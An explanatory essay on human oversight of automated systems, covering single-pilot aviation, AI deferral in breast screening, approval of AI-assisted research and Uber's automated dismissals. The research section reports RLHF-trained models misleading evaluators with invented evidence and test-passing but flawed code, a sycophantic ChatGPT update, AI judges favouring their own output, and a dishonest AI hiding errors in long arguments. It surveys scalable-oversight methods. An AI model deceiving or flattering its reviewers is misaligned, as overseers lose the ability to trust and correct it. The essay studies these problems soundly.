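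In June 2025, EASA's study concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The risks included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, and having nobody to cross-check decisions. The finding also covered flights with two pilots for take-off and landing but one for the cruise, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). EASA reasonably put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard, though it did not prove that smaller crews would be more dangerous.

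EASA has not permanently ruled out single-pilot operations. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before reconsidering, the agency wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic safety backups. By September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in the cockpit, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the ITF transport unions, calls any reduction in pilots "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Unions have an interest in protecting jobs and airlines in saving on wages, so neither side's word settles the question.

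Air France 447 offers some evidence both for and against the value of a second pilot. Two pilots were at the controls, and they still lost the aircraft. But the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, and the pilot flying lowered the nose for a while. A pilot alone would not have had these instructions, which BEA judged imprecise but good enough for the short term.

The crash is stronger evidence against relying on a resting pilot as the backup. The monitoring pilot began calling the captain about 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain arrived about 52 seconds after that. By then the aircraft had left its safe limits, and he had to make sense of an emergency he had not seen begin.

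## Breast screening: choosing which cases a person should judge

When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to deal with the problem it couldn't handle. A breast screening clinic can divide the work more deliberately, because a mammogram can wait while the clinic decides how much human attention it needs. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. Many countries are short of radiologists, so it matters which mammograms need two readers.

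### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial included about 106,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. It randomly assigned half of them to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI and half to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the trial used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

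In the AI-supported half of the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more. Radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the scan without them. Only people decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

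Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan, before the next screening or within two years. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
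|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading, and false alarms were no more common. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore met its aim of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

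Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from finding harmless cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but AI-supported screening found 76 more, while only 11 fewer came to light afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding a dangerous cancer that early can save a life, but some slow-growing cancers would never have done any harm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 53 of the 76 were invasive, so overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain all of them.

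An interim analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group shows how well the score sorted the scans.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

(The software failed to score the other 306 scans, which went to two radiologists as usual.)

Sorting may also have made the radiologists better at reading scans. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and a radiologist who opens a scan with a score of 10 knows that about one in 14 women with that score has cancer. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to exploit this, expecting the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. But the radiologists also had the software's marks, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from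 sorting.

### When to send a case to a person

The general question is when a machine should defer. Let *m* be the machine's chance of getting a case wrong, *h* the person's chance, *L* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of a review. If the machine decides, the expected cost is *mL*. If the person decides, it is *hL* + *k*. Sending the case to the person is therefore worthwhile when

(*m* − *h*) × *L* > *k*

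Suppose an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 5, in whatever units the organisation uses.

| Case | *m* | *h* | Gain, (*m* − *h*) × *L* | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2 | No |
| Strange, and the person copes better | 10% | 4% | 60 | Yes |
| Strange, and the person copes worse | 10% | 12% | −20 | No |

In the routine case, the person makes half as many errors as the machine but is still not worth consulting. A machine's uncertainty is a reason to defer only if the person is likely to do better. In the last case, the machine's uncertainty is justified, but deferring to the person does harm, adding 20 in expected errors and 5 for the review.

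The value of *h* has to reflect how reviewers actually work. A person who rubber-stamps the machine's answers has the same error rate as the machine, so *m* − *h* is zero and the review adds cost without reducing errors.

The same rule applies to MASAI's low-risk scans. If the software alone had cleared the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, it would have missed the six cancers that radiologists found there, so *m* − *h* was about 0.02%. Reading those scans was worthwhile only if finding one of these cancers justifies more than about 5,000 readings. At 50 scans an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of a radiologist's time for each cancer. Many people would consider that worthwhile. But if those hours would find more cancers elsewhere, such as among women waiting for a diagnosis, a health service short of radiologists should use them there.

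### Learning the rule from past cases

CoDoC, from researchers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, was an early system that learned when to defer to a person. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC is added to an existing diagnostic AI and needs only the confidence score that the AI gives each scan.

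CoDoC learns from past cases for which the hospital has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer, such as a biopsy result. For each score, it estimates how often the AI was right and how often the clinician was. Cancers are scarce in such data, so it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. The range of scores in which clinicians did better becomes the deferral zone. New scans with scores inside the zone go to clinicians, who read them without the AI. The AI decides the rest. In effect, CoDoC estimates *m* − *h* for every score. It balances missed cancers against false alarms but does not account for the clinicians' time.

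On past scans from 25,856 British women, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers while finding the same share of cancers. It would have needed 0.7 human readings per scan instead of 2.1.

The results for tuberculosis were less uniform. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that decide from a chest X-ray who needs a tuberculosis test, and it improved three of them. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring to a person hardly ever helped. There was almost nothing to gain even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, so no rule based on those two systems' confidence scores could have made the radiologists useful.

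All of these results were simulated using old records. The clinicians had read every scan, not just the ones CoDoC would have sent them, and they might have performed differently if they had read only hard cases.

Later systems have applied the idea to other diseases and used it to advise radiologists. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar method for grading liver scarring, which cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. In December 2026, Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Harvard Medical School, presented a system that labels each AI reading as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement in uncertain cases. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that radiologists found 95% of cancers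 with these labels, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided.

That is a striking gain, but the test was very unlike screening. Hall also reports that only 66.4% of the radiologists' "no cancer" verdicts were correct without AI, so roughly half the test cases must have been cancers. Bahl herself called for larger studies and for tests in varied screening populations.

### Why unfamiliar cases strain the rule

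CoDoC works if new cases resemble the past cases it learned from. With an out-of-distribution case, both halves of *m* − *h* become doubtful.

The AI can report high confidence on cases it often gets wrong. Suppose a clinic replaces its X-ray equipment, and on some of the new images the AI is wrong 10% of the time but reports a 0.1% chance of error. A person who is wrong on 4% of these images should judge them instead, but the rule uses the AI's reported 0.1% and leaves them all with the AI. Waymo's cars may have had a similar problem when they drove into closed freeway lanes, if they did so without requesting human help.

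The person's error rate is hard to measure because the cases are rare. If a certain kind of scan turns up once in 10,000, a trial the size of MASAI would contain about ten. If radiologists misread one of the ten, their true error rate could be 4% or 12%, and in the earlier example that difference determined whether deferral helped or did harm.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on an unfamiliar population by using the AI behind the British results at an American clinic, where the AI's accuracy fell. After they retuned CoDoC on local scans, it sent roughly half of the cases to radiologists, and the combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. This is encouraging, and a further test suggested that as few as 40 local cases could be enough. But someone had to know that the population was new and supply cases with known answers, so nobody would know to retune CoDoC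 for a fault that had gone unnoticed.

### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and disagreement

Calibration adjusts a machine's predicted probabilities to match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Engineers take cases with known answers that the machine was not trained on and group them by predicted probability. If cancer turns up in 10% of the cases rated at 2%, they correct the scale so that 2% becomes 10%. They then check the corrected scale on new cases.

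Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands points out in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Her team therefore added a separate measure of uncertainty to a mammography AI and applied it to past Dutch scans. The AI decided alone in the 38% of cases where it was certain, and two radiologists read the others. Cancer detection and recalls were almost the same as when two radiologists read every scan. The measure did pick out the harder cases, since the AI ranked a random cancer above a random healthy scan 96% of the time on the scans it was certain about, compared with 87% on the rest.

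The AI missed one cancer that the original screening had found. It classified a 52-year-old woman's scan as clear with high confidence, but she had an early cancer that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The first of the two radiologists who read her scan had also missed it.

Calibration also goes out of date. The makers of MASAI's software set its scale so that about a tenth of scans would get each score, but in Sweden only 7% scored 10. New versions can shift the scale again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%. A clinic that keeps its old threshold after such an update is no longer using the rule it tested.

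A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead checks whether a scan resembles the training data. It typically converts each training image and each new scan into a list of numbers that summarises its features, then measures how far the new scan is from the closest training images. Engineers choose a cut-off that few ordinary scans exceed, and any scan beyond it goes to a person, however confident the AI is. MASAI used a crude equivalent, sending scans that the software could not score to two radiologists.

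Such a detector will raise many false alarms because strange cases are rare. If 100 of 100,000 scans are strange, a detector that flags 90 of those and 1% of the ordinary ones will flag 1,089 scans, 92% of them ordinary. It is still worth having under the costs used earlier. Each strange scan sent to a person saves 55 after subtracting the cost of the review, or 4,950 in total, and each ordinary one wastes 3, or 2,997 in total. But if people err on 12% of strange scans, the detector loses money on both kinds. It also can't help with a scan that looks ordinary but contains a type of cancer the AI has never learned to recognise.

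Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Engineers train several models separately, for instance on different samples of the data, and run them all on each scan. If the models put the chance of cancer at 2%, 3% and 40%, the case goes to a person. The models have all learned the same answer for familiar scans, but they have to extrapolate on unfamiliar ones and may do so differently. Because they usually share most of their data and much of their design, they may also all make the same mistake.

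Replacing one of the models with a person makes shared mistakes less likely. In the most common design described in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, AI replaces one of the two radiologists, and another specialist settles any disagreement between the AI and the remaining radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did. The drawback is that a person still has to read every scan.

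### Random audits

Unlike these methods, a random audit doesn't rely on a visible sign of trouble. The clinic picks a random sample of the cases the machine kept, has people judge them without seeing the machine's answers, and compares their judgments with the machine's. The sample has to be random, because the clinic can't use the cases the machine deferred to learn about the ones it was confident about but got wrong.

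Errors are so rare that auditing is difficult. Suppose software alone had cleared MASAI's 30,464 low-risk scans, including six with cancers a radiologist could have found, and the clinic had audited some of those scans.

| Share audited | Scans read | Chance of finding a missed cancer | The same chance if misses rose tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 305 | 6% | 45% |
| 5% | 1,523 | 26% | 95% |

A 1% audit would probably miss even a tenfold failure, but a 5% audit would almost certainly catch it and would take about 30 hours of reading, compared with 609 hours for all the scans. These figures are based on an auditor who misses nothing, which is optimistic for someone who sees one cancer in 5,000 scans. Mixing in scans with known cancers, as Evans and colleagues did, would keep the auditor alert and show how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

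Cancer registries provide a slower audit at little extra cost, since they record interval cancers among women whose scans the machine cleared. This audit covers everybody, but a fault could continue for many months before enough cases appeared to reveal it.

### Letting AI clear scans alone

People still read every scan in MASAI. Gommers said the trial's results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read each scan, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). A Spanish trial used the same software but declared scans scoring 1 to 7 normal with no radiologist involved. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The researchers compared this approach with ordinary reading by two radiologists for 31,301 women.

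Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Across the whole group, that is about 31 more cancers found and 220 more women recalled. Clearing scans can't have found those cancers, so the gain must have come from the AI's help with the scans that people read. The increases in detection and recalls appeared with ordinary mammograms but not with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

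A study of past Norwegian tomosynthesis scans suggests that letting AI clear scans without a human reader could remove about 70% of human reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, according to Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. MASAI's interim figures are similar, since the six cancers among low-risk scans were 2.5% of the total. Without those six, screening would still have found 238 cancers in the AI group, compared with 203 in the slightly larger group with two radiologists.

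The best argument for letting AI clear low-risk scans is that a programme that does so could still find more cancers than most women's screening finds now. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, adds that radiologists would have more time for difficult cases and for patients. She also asks whether finding more cancers will reduce deaths, which neither trial has yet shown.

Opponents can point out that the radiologist has information the image lacks. In MASAI, a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women reported, such as a lump. A clinic could therefore have a radiologist judge the case of every woman who reports a symptom, whatever her score.

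A harder objection is that nobody would be looking if the software began to fail. The heart-sound experiment suggests that a doctor who is looking may not notice either, so the human reader is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The Spanish researchers instead want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme adopts their method, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

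Many women would also object to having their scan read only by AI. Verboom noted that women in screening programmes generally view AI favourably, but most want at least one radiologist to read their scan. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, most of the women interviewed wanted radiologists to do all the reading, without AI assistance. A 5% audit of low-scoring scans would protect these women as a group, but 19 out of 20 women with low scores would still get a result that no person had checked.

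## Approving AI research that the approver cannot fully check

People who run a breast screening programme eventually learn about many of its mistakes, because missed cancers grow and doctors find them. Someone who approves an AI's research may never get similar evidence of a mistake. When the AI proposes an experiment, nobody knows the result yet, and the AI may understand the subject better than the approver. AI companies already face this problem, because they use their own models to help build the next ones.

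### Who does what in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kinds of task also changed over those months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may simply have got better at choosing what to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving complex code for running finished models.

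People still supplied many of the ideas. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed had come from humans, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They complained about the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

The amount of work to review has grown quickly. In October, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. A researcher who only reviewed for a full eight hours would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday (480 minutes ÷ 5.7).

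DeepMind described a similar division of labour in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. That figure doesn't show how much the person added, since one useful hint and a complete rewrite would both count. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in that month or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

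Outsiders have trouble settling such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so anyone who relies on the conclusion is also approving research that they cannot fully check.

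Epoch AI, a research organisation, graded models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's grading scheme and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

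Those are weaknesses that a reviewer could easily miss. A report that buries its most important result can still be accurate in every sentence.

### Research that a test can score

AI does much better at research when a test can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

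A person could approve such a method without understanding why it works, as long as they trust the measurement. The ten failures were well understood beforehand, so people had already done the difficult work of defining them. A method could still lower the score on a test of deception by teaching the model to recognise the test. The approver would help most by measuring the behaviour in another way that the agents had not seen.

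Whether an approver catches an error can depend on which test they run. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes how an agent rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, in a faster programming language. The new version was at least twice, and sometimes 20 times, as fast, but the agent's early attempts at two of the more complex methods contained mistakes that users would have struggled to notice in the results. In one, the agent inverted a control setting, so the program used 1/*x* where the user had asked for *x*. Researchers found a separate error in the calculation only when they ran a detailed calibration test on thousands of synthetic datasets.

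Synthetic data are useful here because the researcher chooses the true values before generating the data. If a method produces ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, the researcher can run it on 1,000 datasets and check that about 900 of the ranges do. If only 700 do, the method is wrong, even if every answer looks reasonable and nobody has found the faulty line of code. The approver needs to know which test to run, which is a different skill from writing or reading the program.

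AI now also shows good judgment in choosing the next experiment when results come back quickly. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task.

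In December 2025, the best model was less than a third as efficient as the best human attempts. The best models' efficiency then doubled about every three months, which amounts to about an eightfold increase in nine months if the trend was steady. So a company's decision last winter to have people approve every experiment may have been right at the time but wrong by autumn.

### Judging a proposal before the results are in

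*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can judge which of two AI safety proposals is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Guessing between two options would give 50% on average. A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 agreements, with a plausible range of 50% to 69%. Picking the best of several models also makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. If ten models all guessed independently, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one reached 55. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, but with so few pairs, a model that was guessing could easily score 42% or 58%.

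The human figure also deserves some caution, because the labels are themselves expert opinions. Suppose one expert labels each pair, a second expert judges it independently, and each is right with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. A model that agreed with such labels 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time, so the gap between people and the model would be 23 percentage points instead of 17. But if the experts had learned the same fashions from the same conferences, they could often agree without being right, and the test would partly measure how well a model had picked up those fashions.

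The two tests' results are compatible. A researcher in TasteVal who chooses a poor experiment sees a disappointing result and can try something else, while a judge in TASTE has to predict from a written proposal what will prove valuable, without seeing any results. The tests also used different models, tasks and human comparisons, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answered no, based on early evidence from another new test. That answer could change quickly, because models' abilities in AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

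This suggests that, for now, people should choose the research directions and the tests for success, while agents search for methods that pass those tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar distinction in an interview with MIT Technology Review. He trusted AI with experiments that had once taken him a week to code, but not with designing complex systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

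### Approval as a training signal

A mistaken approval lets one bad output through. It does more damage if the company also uses approvals to train the model, because the model then learns to produce more outputs like it.

A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

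*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*B − *r*A))

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one people choose, and a lead of two points raises that chance to 88%. Engineers then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. The reward model's training data records which output people chose, but not which one was correct.

A simpler case, in which a reviewer approves or rejects each output, shows why that matters. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct, *a* the chance that the reviewer approves a correct one, and *f* the chance that they approve a wrong one. Then

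approval rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct outputs and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, and a fraction *p* of all outputs are correct. Training can raise the overall approval rate by making more outputs correct, which raises *p*, or by making wrong ones more convincing, which raises *f*.

| | Outputs correct | Wrong outputs approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
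| Before training | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| Model becomes more accurate | 75% | 40% | 77.5% |
| Model becomes more convincing | 50% | 65% | 77.5% |

The company sees the same improvement in both cases. Convincing errors also weaken later training, because they narrow the gap between a correct output's chance of approval and a wrong one's. That gap, *a* − *f*, is 50 percentage points before training but only 25 in the last row. If a reviewer approves everything, *a* and *f* are equal, and training rewards correct outputs no more than wrong ones.

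*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how RLHF changes the share of wrong outputs that people accept. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check these judgments. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

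Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, they learned to write harder-to-read code that passed the tests evaluators tended to try, even when it was partly wrong. The models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But a researcher with 84 minutes to check a full day of an agent's work is also short of time.

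A larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and it began to flatter users excessively. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements and most users' reactions looked good, giving users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

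Mitchell and colleagues cite later studies with similar findings. In one, models agreed with users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted those models. In another, Sharma and colleagues found some real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions became less well matched to reality, although the users rated those conversations favourably. These studies are good evidence that people's approval can differ from their interests, but weaker evidence that training on approval caused the difference.

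Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem could reinforce itself when people supervise agents. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Because such plans require less thought, reviewers examine the next ones even less closely, and their approvals become an even worse guide for training. This can happen without the developer intending it if they measure approval but not how carefully reviewers check.

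No experiment has measured the whole loop, which would occur only if developers used such approvals in training. But Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests how weak the training signal could become. Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 or more prompts. If they had approved 98% of safe commands throughout, proposing a safe command instead of a dangerous one would have raised the chance of approval by about 15 percentage points early on, but only three later.

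Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. They also propose comparing approvals with independent measures of how well people are reviewing, such as whether they catch planted errors, before using the approvals in training. A developer could go further and discard approvals from anyone who had just missed a planted error.

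An alternative is to train AI on automatic scores instead of human approval. This avoids relying on a tired reviewer where a reliable test exists, as it does for much of programming and for computer-checked proofs. It helps less with choosing between two safety proposals, where human or AI opinion may be the only score available.

### Critiques, debate and smaller parts

Researchers have therefore studied scalable oversight, meaning ways to help a weaker judge assess a stronger system. The simplest is to have another AI criticise the work, which gives the reviewer a list of possible faults to check. A reviewer who would not have noticed an inverted setting can often confirm it once someone points to the line.

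In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those by paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone, but they made a real contribution by reporting fewer nonexistent ones.

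In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

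The judges in that experiment lacked information that the debaters could supply by quoting the story, but a research reviewer may have every file and still not understand the method. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges and found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge could not see. On tasks where both had the same information, such as mathematics, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

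Debate may also become less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had stronger and weaker models compete in four games. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed if it were rated 400 points below the model it oversaw, on a scale like the one used in chess, where the stronger player would be expected to score about 91%. The overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 10.0% of the time when looking for a hidden flaw in code. The games greatly simplify real oversight, and these percentages don't predict how a research laboratory would fare, but they suggest that a weaker overseer does far better at some tasks than others.

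A third approach is to break the work into parts small enough for a person to check. This would suit the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Few people could judge the whole argument, but many more could check whether a particular sign is correct.

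Checking an argument part by part becomes harder as the number of parts grows. If an argument has 40 steps and the checker wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, a sound argument has a 55% chance of drawing at least one objection (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), which somebody then has to settle. Checking each part separately can also miss some faults, because no single part contains them. Every line of the theatre's booking code was correct for the request as the agent had understood it, but the code was missing a condition.

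A dishonest AI system could exploit an approver's inability to check everything by making an argument so long that even an honest opponent who knows it is wrong can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate to address this problem. One model splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first model then has to challenge a particular estimate, so the second can express doubt without locating the error. The paper proves that honest play can succeed under certain conditions. One is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimates, and it is uncertain how much real research meets that condition.

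All three methods rely on an AI helper, which may make the same mistakes as the AI that did the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their abilities grew. In Epoch's tests in November 2026, the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

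As with the permission prompts, a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. If a critic misses an error because it shares the research agent's misunderstanding, another critic built from the same model will probably miss it too. Two favourable reviews may then make the approver more confident without good reason. A debate between two copies of one model could fail in the same way if neither copy detects the decisive error.

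Choosing a helper from another company should reduce the overlap, though Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often share errors. An experiment or a calculation with a known answer is a better safeguard, because a shared misunderstanding cannot change its result. A laboratory can also plant errors in the work that the helper reviews and count how many the helper catches. This requires people who know enough to write errors of the relevant kind.

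The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which had more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations. People may then struggle to understand and verify that oversight. An employee who signs off such an evaluation would be approving one model's judgement of another, and would need some way to tell whether either model was wrong.

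## When the law counts a human sign-off as a decision

Someone who approves an AI's decision about another person's livelihood may have to justify that approval in court, as Uber found in April 2023, whereas an employee who approves an AI's research is accountable mainly to their own company.

This case concerned Uber's ride-hailing business, which had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, cutting off their income from the app. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's explanation of how it made those decisions. Uber said that a program called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. It said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

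On paper, this was a stronger safeguard than a permission prompt. The two staff members had instructions to investigate, and Uber could close a driver's account only if both agreed. In 2021, a district court relied on Uber's explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

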